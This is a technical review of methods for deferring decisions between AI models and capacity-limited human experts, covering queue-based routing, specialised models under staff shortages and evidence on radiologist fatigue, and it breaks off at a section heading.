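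$$Q_a \leftarrow \max\{0,\; Q_a + I_a - \alpha_a\}$$

where $I_a$ is 1 if the agent received the task and 0 otherwise. The next task goes to the agent with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a(x) - \eta\, Q_a$$

Here $\hat\mu_a(x)$ is the agent's estimated chance of being right, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty for overuse.

A hospital might want a doctor to read 10 per cent of its images and a model to read the rest. Each image the doctor reads adds 0.9 to her virtual queue. If she gets the first three, her total is 2.7 and the model's is zero. With $\eta$ at 0.05, she receives the fourth only if her estimated chance of being right is at least 0.135 higher than the model's. Each image the model reads lowers her total by 0.1 and raises its own by 0.1, so after 14 images its total exceeds hers and the penalty falls on the model. She may then receive an image that the model is slightly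 more likely to read correctly, because her 10 per cent share is a quota to fill.

The penalty $\eta Q_a$ is a moving estimate of the agent's shadow price. If the doctor is much better than the model on many images, her virtual queue grows until the penalty sends enough of those images elsewhere. BACID similarly uses the length of a real queue to set the price. Dividing both sides of its admission rule by $\beta$ shows that it admits a post when the loss avoided, $r_k\ell_k$, is at least $Q_k/\beta$.

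A larger $\eta$ keeps agents closer to their targets, but it lets their recent workload outweigh their skill. Wu and colleagues prove that this reduces total reward by at most $\eta T$, beyond the reward lost while learning the agents' accuracy. They also prove that with $A$ agents the virtual queues never exceed order $A/\eta$, which limits how many tasks above target an agent can receive. With 10,000 tasks, two agents and $\eta$ at 0.01, the first bound is 100 correct decisions and the second is of the order of 200 tasks. At the bank, 200 extra reviews could be two full days of work, so the guarantee controls yearly workload much better than daily workload.

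### What each method needs to know

The four methods differ in the facts they take as given, and their guarantees use different standards of comparison.

| Method | Form of the limit | Known in advance | Learned in use | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saketos and colleagues | Queue with a maximum length | Costs, number of rounds, service speed, how common each confidence level is | Model's accuracy at each level | Total extra cost of order $\sqrt{KT}$ against the best policy with the same queue |
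| Lykouris and Weng | Queue with changing staff | Post lifetimes and review speeds | Harmfulness of each type | Extra loss per period of order $\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, plus a learning cost that shrinks |
| Reid and colleagues | Total spending | Budget and number of rounds | Human and model performance, cost of deferral | Bounded regret against the best fixed rule that meets the budget on average |
| Wu and colleagues | Long-run share for each agent | Target shares | Each agent's accuracy | Extra loss of at most $\eta T$ plus the cost of learning, with shares close to target |

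Saketos and colleagues show that their worst-case guarantee still holds if the system also has to learn the service speed and the mix of confidence levels, but they assume that neither changes over time. This is a problem for a bank whose analysts go on leave or whose applications surge after an advertising campaign. KL-PBD would still become more selective as the backlog grew, but it would set its thresholds using the wrong forecast. Lykouris and Weng allow both arrivals and staffing to change without warning, though they assume that each type of post stays equally harmful over time.

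No method of managing a queue can make up for a lasting shortage of experts. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models an AI system whose reliability sometimes declines. One response is to send people more cases during the decline and let those cases wait in the queue. But when too many cases arrive, or reliability falls too far, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. If the bank required human review whenever its model had less than a 90 per cent chance of being right, and 130 applications a day met that condition, the analysts' backlog would grow by 30 applications a day. After 20 working days it would reach 600, or six days' work.

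## What is lost when capacity shrinks or changes

When the bank's analysts are away and their cases cannot wait, the model has to decide applications it would normally defer. The harm depends partly on whether the model learned to handle such applications. Okati and colleagues train a model to concentrate on the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues think this approach is unwise wherever the number of available experts can change from day to day.

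### A specialised model with the wrong policy

A small simulation by Okati and colleagues shows what specialising can gain. They drew 72 points between −3 and 3, with correct answers given by the S-shaped curve

$$S_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta x}}$$

The curve is gentle ($\theta = 1$) in two quarters of the range and steep ($\theta = 5$) in the other two. The model can use only one value of $\theta$, so it cannot fit both. The experts' answers are right on average but have random errors, whose variance ranges from 0.001 to 0.008 depending on the quarter.

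| Training of the model | Triage policy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| To decide everything | None | 0.0053 |
| To decide everything | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
| For triage | Best for this model | 0.0009 |
| For triage | Best for the other model | 0.0031 |

Adding deferral to the ordinary model removes about 60 per cent of its loss, and specialising the model removes more than half of what is left. But the specialised model fits only part of the range well. In the last row, the policy leaves the model some points it fits badly and sends the experts some it fits well, so the loss is higher than for an ordinary model with a suitable policy.

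The last row shows the effect of using the wrong policy for the model, not the effect of experts being absent. All the experts were still available, and the simulation had no workload limit ($b = 1$). In a real shortage there would be less expert time, but the designer could still choose the best use for it.

### What a shortage would do

The effect of a shortage can be calculated from the simulation's formulas. The loss of 0.0009 is consistent with a model that has learned the gentle curve and defers the steep half of the range, where the experts are most accurate. The table compares this model with the best single compromise, a curve with $\theta$ of about 2. Its values apply if the designer recalculates the error gaps for each model and gives the remaining expert time to the points with the largest gaps.

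| Share experts can review | Compromise model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 25% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| None | 0.010 | 0.018 |

The compromise model's loss without experts is about twice the 0.0053 that Okati and colleagues report, perhaps because the losses are scaled differently. The comparison between columns is therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

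Specialising still gives a lower loss after half the experts have gone, because the remaining experts take the points where the model is worst. At $x = -0.75$, for example, the specialised model predicts 0.32 when the correct answer is 0.02. The advantage disappears when experts can review only about one point in seven. If experts could review half the points on most days and none on the others, the specialised model would have the lower average loss unless they were absent on more than about one day in five.

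The triage policy has to change when the staffing does. If experts reviewed a quarter of the points, and the designer kept the old policy but sent a random half of the deferred points back to the specialised model, the loss would be about 0.009 instead of 0.003.

### How strong is the objection to specialising?

Leitão and colleagues objected in 2022 that training that ignores the deferred cases leaves the model unable to decide them if fraud analysts become unavailable. It also leaves the model unable to advise the analysts on those cases, which matters in workplaces where people see a model's score before deciding. Alves and colleagues repeat the first point as a reason to train the classifier separately.

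The DeCCaF experiments don't test how a shortage of experts affects a specialised model, because DeCCaF and the one-vs-all method used the same classifier, trained on all the alerts. The FiFAR scenarios in which half the analysts were missing have the same limitation.

A small deferral budget also limits the loss. The bank's analysts take at most a tenth of applications, so its model still learns from the other nine-tenths. Suppose specialising prevents two errors a day among the 900 applications the model normally keeps, but causes 20 extra errors among the other 100 if the model has to decide those too. On a day without analysts, the bank makes 18 more errors than it would with a model that hadn't specialised. Specialising still reduces errors overall if such days are rarer than one in ten.

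The bank could also keep an ordinary model in reserve and use it only for applications that the analysts would have taken, while the specialised model handled the rest. In the simulation, this pair would have a loss of about 0.005 with no experts, half that of the compromise model alone. The remaining objection would be having to maintain two models. But the pair does so well partly because a single curve fits this task poorly. A large network that can already fit both kinds of case gains less from specialising and loses less when experts are away.

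### Training for one workload and working at another

The closest published test comes from rejection learning. *SelectiveNet* trains a classifier together with a rule for refusing cases, with a target coverage set in advance. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, it trained five models for coverages from 70 to 90 per cent, then adjusted each model's threshold to reach each of those coverages. The table compares some of the results with those of an ordinary classifier that refuses its least confident cases. Each figure is the percentage of kept images that the model misclassified.

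| Training | Keeping 70% | Keeping 80% | Keeping 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 70% coverage | 0.32 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| For 80% coverage | 0.34 | 0.86 | 2.40 |
| For 90% coverage | 0.51 | 0.79 | 2.43 |
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 1.05 | 2.89 |

If a team plans to review 30 per cent of images but has time for only 10 per cent, the model trained for the original plan makes about two more errors per 1,000 images than one trained for the new workload, but still about two fewer than the ordinary classifier. Over this range, the harm that Alves and colleagues predict is small, and specialising remains the better choice.

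Having more expert capacity than a model was trained for can also be a problem. The model trained to keep 90 per cent of images did worse than the ordinary classifier when it kept only 70 per cent, though the difference was less than one error per 1,000 images and within the variation between runs.

The experiment does not test the case that matters most to the objection, a day when nobody is available and coverage is 100 per cent. One sign that the specialised models might do badly there is a plot of the internal features of a network trained for 70 per cent coverage. The refused images of aeroplanes, ships and birds are mixed together, while an ordinary network keeps the classes fairly well apart. On the other hand, half of *SelectiveNet*'s training objective comes from an auxiliary output that learns from every image. Okati and colleagues' algorithm does not train its models on deferred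 cases, so they could be weaker on those cases.

Two other studies of rejection learning report conflicting results at full coverage. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) found that an ordinary classifier did better there than all the methods designed to refuse cases. In *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), two methods that give the network an extra "abstain" answer had error rates of 6.05 and 6.12 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 6.79 per cent for ordinary training. The first method also uses the model's own predictions during training, which may help for reasons unrelated to refusal, and the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers. Still, learning to refuse doesn't necessarily make a model worse when it has to decide every case.

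Studies with experts have varied things other than capacity. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* uses the right design for this question, freezing its trained models before changing the expert, but it changes the expert's accuracy rather than the number of cases the expert can take. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* lets experts come and go, but its system keeps learning as they do, so the results don't measure how a fixed model would perform. DeSalvo and colleagues leave changing availability to future work.

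### What the capacity curves measure

Many papers plot error against the share of cases that people review. Okati and colleagues train a new model for each budget, so each point on their curves represents an organisation that planned for that level of staffing. The curves therefore don't predict what happens when staff leave and the model stays the same.

They used two data sets with several human answers per case. Hatespeech has 24,783 tweets, each labelled by three to five people as hate speech, offensive or neither. They also took 10,000 galaxy images from Galaxy Zoo, each classified by more than 30 people as one of two types. They treated the answer most people gave as correct. When the policy deferred a case, they drew a human decision at random from the recorded answers, so if a tweet's labellers had split two to one, the chance of a human error was one in three.

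Okati and colleagues' algorithm had the lowest error of the five methods at every budget tested. One of the other methods used an ordinary model with the same kind of learned triage policy, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of specialising the model. That benefit is less certain because a later comparison by Mozannar and colleagues favoured separate training, although it gave Okati and colleagues' algorithm only single expert decisions.

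During training, the loss was large at small budgets and fell considerably once people could take at least 40 per cent of cases. Specialising may therefore do little for a fraud team that can review only 5 or 10 per cent of cases.

Test error was lowest at a budget of 0.8 on Hatespeech and 0.6 on Galaxy Zoo, and was higher at a budget of 1. Okati and colleagues suggest viewing these as the best levels of automation among those they tried. But the budget is only an upper limit, so an ideal policy's error would never rise as the budget grows. The rise beyond 0.8 and 0.6 must therefore come from imperfections in the learned model and policy, or from chance.

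On Hatespeech, the policy deferred almost every tweet when the budget allowed, even though deferring fewer gave a lower error rate. One possible reason is that training used cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the system gave the correct answer, while the graph shows the error rate. On Galaxy Zoo, the policy left some images with the model even at a budget of 1. In either case, a manager with spare reviewers would do better to choose the budget using validation data than to set it as high as staffing allows.

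### Curves with fixed shares

Wu and colleagues varied the quotas of two agents in their online system, setting the first agent's share at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 per cent. The table gives each agent's accuracy alone and the range of improvements over random assignment across all five shares and four versions of the method.

| Task | Accuracy of the two agents | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|
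| Camelyon17: detecting tumours in tissue images | 69% and 69% | 4.3–8.0 points |
| Bank: predicting who will open a term deposit | 91% and 53% | 4.8–10.7 points |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions | 32% and 47% | 2.5–6.2 points |
| ImageNet16H: recognising distorted photographs | 77% and 86% | 1.3–4.2 points |

All the agents were models except in the last task, where a person worked with an image classifier on 200 photographs, each repeated ten times.

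In the Camelyon17 experiment, the two agents were classifiers trained at different hospitals and tested on images from a third. They were equally accurate overall, so using either one alone, or dividing the work between them at random, would give an error rate of 31 per cent. Giving one agent the first fifth of the work reduced this by at least 4.3 percentage points. Raising its share from a fifth to a half could reduce it by no more than a further 3.8 points. The curve of error rate against share is therefore steepest near the ends, as the theory of diminishing returns predicts, and losing a little capacity raises the error rate only slightly unless the team had little to begin with.

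On the Bank task, one agent was much better than the other. Under random assignment, moving every ten percentage points of work from the stronger agent to the weaker one adds 3.8 points to the error rate, which would reach 28 per cent at equal shares. Better assignment reduced the loss from the quota, but even the largest improvement in the table would leave the error rate at about 17 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the stronger agent alone.

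Replacing each point on a quota curve with the lowest error at that human share or any smaller one gives the curve for an upper limit on human work, with no limit on the model. On Camelyon17, with one of the agents standing in for a human, the error would fall to its minimum near equal shares and stay there as the limit rises, instead of climbing back to 31 per cent.

Wu and colleagues come closer to this arrangement in a further test on the Bank data, which adds a third agent with no workload limit and a 30 per cent error rate. The system did better than the unlimited agent alone and better than random assignment between the other two. But the shares of the two limited agents still added up to the whole workload, so the test doesn't show what happens when there is too little expert time for all the cases.

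How strictly the system enforces the shares also affects the curve. When Wu and colleagues raised the penalty for departing from the shares on Camelyon17, the error rate rose towards that of random assignment. Some of the increase in error that seems to come from limited capacity can therefore come from keeping to the limit from one case to the next.

### The cost of learning a new team

When the agents had equal shares of the work on Camelyon17, the online system had an error rate of about 23 per cent. An offline version with no capacity limit, which learned each agent's strengths from all the test data before assigning any cases, had an error rate of 16 per cent. The offline version happened to divide the work almost equally, so the capacity limit explains little of the difference. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to learning online. The true effect of learning online is probably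 smaller, because the offline version assigned the same cases it had learned from.

Even so, the difference is nearly as large as the whole improvement over random assignment. A bank that replaces an absent analyst with a temporary one may keep its capacity at 100 reviews and still lose accuracy, because the system has not yet learned which cases the newcomer judges accurately.

Batch size affects this learning too. In the batch version, the system first sets a whole number of tasks for each agent, then finds the best assignment that matches those numbers. If two agents have equal shares and there are 11 tasks, one gets six and the other five, and the virtual queue carries the imbalance into the next batch. On the Bank data, medium-sized batches had an advantage with both the tree-based and the logistic versions of the method. After a change of staff, though, a bank might use smaller batches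 for a while so that the system learns from outcomes sooner.

### Do methods differ more when capacity is low?

Two triage policies that use the same model must give the same result when people review nothing. With a quota, they must also agree when people review everything, so they can differ only when people review some cases but not all. The amount of review at which they differ most depends on the task.

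Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on chest X-rays with a synthetic expert. For detecting an enlarged heart, they measured the chance that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, counting only the images it kept. Whenever the classifier kept fewer than half the images, this chance was at least 0.2 higher with their method than with deferral by confidence. When it keeps few images, a handful of sick patients whom it confidently calls healthy can lower the score sharply. The measure excludes the expert's decisions, so the whole system may have improved by less.

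Narasimhan and colleagues found the opposite. Their post-hoc methods had the largest lead when few cases went to the expert. The 2024 benchmark of rejection methods, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, found no clear winner at any coverage. Between 8 and 14 of its 18 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

The make-up of the team also matters. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) tests systems with experts who were absent from training, using a budget as an upper limit. One version stayed competitive with ordinary single-expert deferral over a range of budgets. On traffic signs and skin lesions, another version stayed competitive only when the experts' skills were highly varied, and it was more sensitive to the budget when their skills were more alike. A method's ranking at one budget and with one team is therefore weak evidence of its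 ranking when either changes.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

At zero capacity, people review nothing and the triage policies have no effect, so any difference between two systems must come from their models. This makes zero capacity the most informative point for the dispute about specialising, but the studies with human decisions leave it out.

A direct test would extend the *SelectiveNet* experiment to human experts. A researcher would train one model for each of several budgets, say 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent, and freeze them. The researcher would then test each model at every capacity level from 0 to 40 per cent, recalculating the triage policy for each combination and counting the errors of the whole system, including the experts'. Hatespeech and Galaxy Zoo would be suitable datasets because they record human answers for every case, and Okati and colleagues have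 published their code.

The results would form a grid, from which an organisation could calculate each model's expected loss under its own staffing pattern:

$$\bar L(m) = \sum_k p_k\, L(\pi^*_{m,k},\, m)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of days with capacity $k$, and $\pi^*_{m,k}$ is the best policy for model $m$ at that capacity. If the model trained for a 10 per cent budget still had a lower expected loss than the one trained for zero under realistic numbers of absences, the bank should specialise. If its extra losses near zero capacity outweighed its gains on normal days, Alves and colleagues would be right.

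The grid should include the arrangement with an ordinary model in reserve and a version in which the policy stays the same after staff leave. Comparing them would separate the harm caused by a specialised model from the harm caused by an outdated policy. The original simulation could not separate the two for a staff shortage.

It should also combine a limit on reviews with sudden absences. A fraud team can face both on the same morning, when two analysts call in sick and the rest can take only 60 cases. *Learning to Help in Multi-Class Settings* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a small device that can send cases to a more powerful server. The paper treats a server that is sometimes unavailable and a cap on the rate of requests as separate scenarios, and keeps the device's own model fixed in both.

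## Whether experts judge as well under a heavier load

When two analysts call in sick, the bank can ask the others to take more cases. Whether this helps depends on how well an analyst judges the fiftieth case of the day compared with the fifth. Almost every method described so far assumes that her accuracy stays the same until she reaches her cap. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption. Their system, FALCON, takes into account how many cases an expert has already handled when deciding whether to defer another.

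### A policy that counts cases

FALCON learns from simulated experts who tire. After $\rho$ cases in a session of length $L$, an expert's chance of being right is

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho \le \hat\rho L \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \bar\rho L)}} & \text{if } \rho > \hat\rho L \end{cases}$$

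Accuracy starts at $w_0$, rises to $w_{\text{peak}}$ during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The fraction $\hat\rho$ sets the end of the warm-up, $\bar\rho$ sets the midpoint of the decline, and $k$ sets its steepness. In one example, an expert has a starting accuracy of 90 per cent, a peak of 100 and a floor of 70. In a session of 100 cases, her accuracy peaks after five cases, then falls to 96 per cent after 20 cases, 85 after 38 and 73 after 60.

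Each deferral adds one to $\rho$, which doesn't change when the model decides a case. The expert doesn't recover during a session but starts the next one fresh. Because each deferral tires the expert for later cases, Zhang and colleagues train the policy by reinforcement learning. The program tries decisions in many simulated sessions and shifts towards those that earned more reward. It gets one point for each correct decision, whether the expert or the model made it.

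Training also has to keep the human share of cases, $J_c$, between a lower bound $d_l$ and an upper bound $d_u$. If $J_r$ is the total reward, the policy maximises

$$J_r - \lambda_u \max(0,\, J_c - d_u) - \lambda_l \max(0,\, d_l - J_c)$$

While the human share is above its upper bound, the multiplier $\lambda_u$ keeps rising, which increases the penalty on deferral until the policy defers less. Similarly, $\lambda_l$ rises while the share is below its lower bound, until the policy defers more. As in Nguyen and colleagues' method, the bounds apply only to averages during training, so a clinic that needed a guaranteed maximum would have to add a hard limit.

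### Gains with simulated experts

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on CIFAR-100, the Chaoyang tissue images, MiceBone and Flickr10K, a set of photographs labelled with emotions. They compared it with Mozannar and Sontag's joint training, the two-stage method of Madras and colleagues, and two methods that adapt to unfamiliar experts. They scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against coverage, which is roughly the average accuracy across all ways of dividing the work.

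| Test | Best older method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Chaoyang | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Flickr10K | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| MiceBone | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100, sustained high performance | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-100, normal fatigue | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100, rapid fatigue | 67.4 | 72.4 |

In the last three rows, every method was trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern. The expert's accuracy stays above 80 per cent under the sustained pattern, but falls from above 90 per cent to below 50 within 80 cases under the rapid one. FALCON's lead was also largest under the rapid pattern. With training on a wider range of curves instead, it led by about 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points on the three patterns.

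Zhang and colleagues describe this wider training as a test of whether FALCON can work with unseen experts. But the new experts' curves come from the same formula as the training curves, so the test doesn't show how FALCON would perform if real fatigue followed a different curve. The simulated declines are also steep. On CIFAR-100, the experts' peak accuracy is between 80 and 100 per cent and their floor is between 40 and 50 per cent.

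It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from tracking fatigue. In the simulator, an expert's chance of being right depends only on how many cases she has taken, not on which ones. If the policy defers 30 images in a session, the expected number of correct human decisions is the same whichever 30 it picks. It therefore does best to defer the 30 that the classifier is least likely to get right, as rejection learning does. Knowing the fatigue curve helps only in deciding how many cases to defer.

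Yet FALCON did better than the older methods even at the same coverage. If deferrals tired the expert equally under every method, most of that lead must come from which images the classifier kept. The older methods may have selected images poorly because they were trained with experts whose errors did not depend on the image. The comparison left out a simple ranking by the classifier's confidence, which ought to do well in this simulator.

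In one test on the Chaoyang images, Zhang and colleagues took the expert's accuracy curve from real people, and FALCON again came first. The curve came from a 1997 experiment on reading mammograms, in which the share of cancers that readers caught fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 cases. However, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) note in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* that these readers also tended to raise fewer false alarms as they went on, an improvement that a curve based only on missed cancers leaves out.

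### What happens during a reading session

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed six laboratory studies and found a similar trade-off in the longer sessions. Over 100 chest X-rays, the share of abnormal cases that readers caught fell by eight percentage points. Over 60 X-rays of possible fractures, that share hardly changed, but readers became much better at recognising normal cases. The share fell most, by 41 points, over 100 chest CT scans, which the software scrolled at a fixed speed. In sessions of only 27 mammograms, readers improved at recognising both normal and abnormal cases.

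These conditions were artificial, since about half the cases in the longer sessions were abnormal and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A much larger study of everyday work came to a different conclusion. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the decisions of 360 readers on mammograms from more than a million women in England. As readers worked through 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, they did not become detectably worse at finding cancer. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent, almost entirely because of fewer false alarms. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

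The data came from a trial in which two readers often worked through the same list in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the cases can't explain the change. The pattern also held among sessions of similar length, so it probably didn't come only from fast, confident readers choosing longer sessions. But readers set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. In an airport study the paper describes, baggage screeners' performance declined noticeably over time only when bags arrived quickly.

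In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, also described there, the cancer detection rate did fall slightly over the first 100 cases of a session, by 0.2 per 1,000 women, but false alarms also fell, by 10 per 1,000. The radiologists therefore got worse only if one missed cancer is as bad as more than 50 false alarms. At the ratio of about 18 to 1 used in Alves and colleagues' main fraud tests, the same change would be an improvement.

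Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers become more reluctant to call a case suspicious as a session goes on, without getting worse at telling positive cases from negative ones. FALCON's curve can't represent this because it has a single accuracy for all cases. A fraud system would need separate curves for missed frauds and wrongful refusals, and one might rise while the other fell.

### Long shifts and busy days

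The evidence on whole shifts is less reassuring but also weaker. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covers 2.9 million examinations read remotely by radiologists, with 4,294 serious errors. The errors came an average of nine hours into a shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. If errors were spread evenly over a 12-hour shift, the average would be six hours. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, unless radiologists also read many more examinations late in their shifts.

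In the same study, shifts with a serious error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. A busier shift has more chances for an error, and the number of examinations varied so much between shifts that those with errors would average about 120 even if every examination carried the same risk. The difference therefore provides almost no evidence that radiologists made more mistakes per examination on busier shifts.

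A rate per examination avoids this problem. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, calculated such rates from 643 errors in brain and spine scans at one American hospital. They found 1.34 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts of up to 19 examinations, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. The second rate is 2.26 times the first, or 126 per cent higher, not 226 per cent higher as they report. They recommend limiting shifts to between 19 and 26 examinations.

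The exact limit should be treated with caution because Ivanovic and colleagues tried many ways of grouping shifts by size and kept the ones that separated the error rates most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. They also didn't adjust for shift length or the difficulty of the scans. An earlier paper, *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023), considered several possible causes together. According to Medical Xpress (2023), higher volume was still associated with 1.27 times the odds of error, but weekend work was associated with 1.69 times the odds.

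The effect on deferral depends on the true error rate, including the mistakes that quality checks miss. Ivanovic and colleagues cite other studies that put the rate of major errors in radiology at 2 to 6 per cent. If a radiologist's rate were 2 per cent on a light shift and rose in the same proportion, it would be about 4.5 per cent on a heavy one. The error gap on every case would then shrink by about 0.025. That could reverse the decision on a borderline case, but not where the model is far less reliable than the radiologist.

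Studies of night work are also inconsistent. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites serious error rates of 0.15 per cent by day and 0.23 per cent overnight for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, but almost equal rates for other scans. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected 25 per cent of the daytime reports and 22 per cent of the night reports written by 14 junior doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2022), in *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology*, conclude that the evidence is too thin to set sound limits, and that badly chosen limits could do more harm than having none.

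Very long or busy shifts probably reduce accuracy. But none of these studies found the pattern seen in FALCON's experts, whose accuracy rises briefly and then falls steeply, all within 100 cases. The English data contradict that pattern for self-paced mammography.

### When only the harder cases remain

Deferral also changes which cases experts see. If the bank's analysts reviewed only the applications that Alves and colleagues' alert model flagged, they would find fraud in about 11 per cent of their cases instead of 1 per cent.

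People search differently when their target is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped extra cases into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists, where about 1 per cent of women had cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers than six of them did in a laboratory test where cancer was much more common. The laboratory setting may explain part of the difference. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding fake targets to simulated screening tasks helped people find more real ones but almost tripled the false alarm rate, to about 20 per cent.

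Once the model has removed the obviously honest applications, the bank's analysts might therefore catch more frauds but also refuse more honest customers. Error rates measured on the old mix of applications would give the wrong gaps for the new one. Changing the budget would change the mix again, so the bank would need to measure its analysts' accuracy on the cases they receive.

A smaller change in the mix of cases may do little harm. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* examines a system that removes the 47 per cent of examinations least likely to show cancer, which include 7 per cent of the cancers. Cancer is then about 1.8 times as common in the remaining examinations as it was in the full set. The analysis assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations exactly as before, which is more plausible for a change of this size than for the bank's tenfold increase.

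Harder cases also take longer. In the English screening data, the median time per case was 36 seconds and the mean was 69. The quickest half of the cases therefore averaged at most 36 seconds, and the rest at least 102. If a model took over the quickest half, readers would have half as many cases, but their reading time would fall by at most about a quarter. Some of the long times may be due to interruptions, but a cap on cases based on the old average time could still leave readers with too much work.

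Easy cases may also help radiologists judge images. *Radiologist burnout* argues that seeing many normal images helps radiologists recalibrate their sense of what is normal. FALCON can't represent either effect, since every deferred case adds the same amount of fatigue and cases the model handles add none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases may be more tiring and plan to include this in later work.

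### Experts whose accuracy drifts

FALCON needs an assumed curve, whereas *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* presents a system that learns the pattern from an expert's record. One version has a separate deferral rule for each position in a session. Another updates a memory with whether the expert was right on earlier deferred cases.

The researchers tested both on CIFAR-10 images, using the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The table shows the percentage of the whole system's decisions that were correct.

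| Annotator's pattern | Ignores time | Timetable | Memory with feedback | Memory without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a sharp decline | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| A temporary lapse, then recovery | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Early improvement, then a gradual decline | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

The timetable did as well as the memory, and withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing the usual pattern in advance. Feedback became more useful when an annotator's accuracy dropped in a way not included in training, but even then it added less than a point. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

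The researchers chose these three annotators from the only 18 people, out of 2,571 in the data set, whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. For most of the others, a system that ignored time would probably have worked nearly as well.

The test with chest X-rays is even more informative about ordinary fatigue. The researchers based the pattern of decline on a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts needed more changes as the day went on. They scaled it so that accuracy ranged from 69.5 to 88.5 per cent, the range among individual radiologists in another study. Drift of that size was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week, so they enlarged it until accuracy ranged from about 50 to 100 per cent. With the larger drift, the chance of ranking a patient with a given condition above one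 without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. They call this a stress test and say it doesn't estimate how real radiologists perform.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* lets experts' skills and availability change without a known pattern. The system learns only from the decision it chose, so if it predicts an answer itself, it doesn't find out whether an expert would have been right. It therefore sometimes picks an answer or an available expert at random to detect when an expert has improved.

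Random choices would be expensive for a bank, because some would be arbitrary acceptances or refusals. In the experiments, the system chose at random in round $t$ with a probability equal to the smaller of one half and $10/\sqrt{t}$. At 1,000 applications a day, it would still choose at random for about 100 a day after ten working days, and about 30 a day after 100 days. The system tracks only whether an expert is available, so it could send one analyst far more cases than she could handle.

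### Fixed caps and caps that follow the expert

A fixed cap can allow for ordinary fatigue. Suppose an analyst's chance of error rises by 0.001 with each case she has already handled that day. She has 40 cases, and the 25 least valuable each have an error gap of 0.03 when she is fresh. Each extra case means one more decision at the end of her day, when she is most tired. After about 30 cases, fatigue has added 0.03 to her chance of error, which cancels the benefit of deferring another case. The bank can therefore set her cap at 30 every day without tracking how tired she is.

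If she tires twice as fast on a bad day, the best cap is about 15. Keeping it at 30 would cause about 0.2 extra errors that day. If one day in ten is bad, perfect tracking would prevent roughly one error every ten weeks. A tracking system could easily cost more than preventing those errors is worth, and it would create a record of her mistakes that managers might use for other purposes.

Tracking requires quick feedback, and it is more useful when accuracy falls far enough to change many decisions and the timing varies from day to day. A hospital with long on-call shifts might meet these conditions if a second doctor checks the reports within hours. A bank that learns about missed frauds months later could not detect a drop in an analyst's accuracy the same afternoon. If accuracy falls at the same time every day, scheduling lower caps late in the shift would achieve most of the benefit.

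Choosing a better unit for the cap may help more. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that a radiologist read at most six CT or MRI examinations an hour, and at most two if they are complex. An hourly limit like this allows for difficulty and prevents a rush at the end of the day. A bank could do the same by counting expected minutes of work instead of cases. Before adding anything more elaborate, it could check for fatigue as the English trial did, by giving two analysts the same alerts in opposite orders and comparing their errors.

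## What clinical studies show about cutting human workload

Clinical studies can show whether deferral would reduce practising doctors' workload and whether it would leave patients worse off. Most of the large studies concern breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram even though breast radiologists are in short supply. Some researchers have used past decisions to estimate what a deferral system would have done. Others have changed how radiologists work and recorded the results.

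### Moving effort to the harder images

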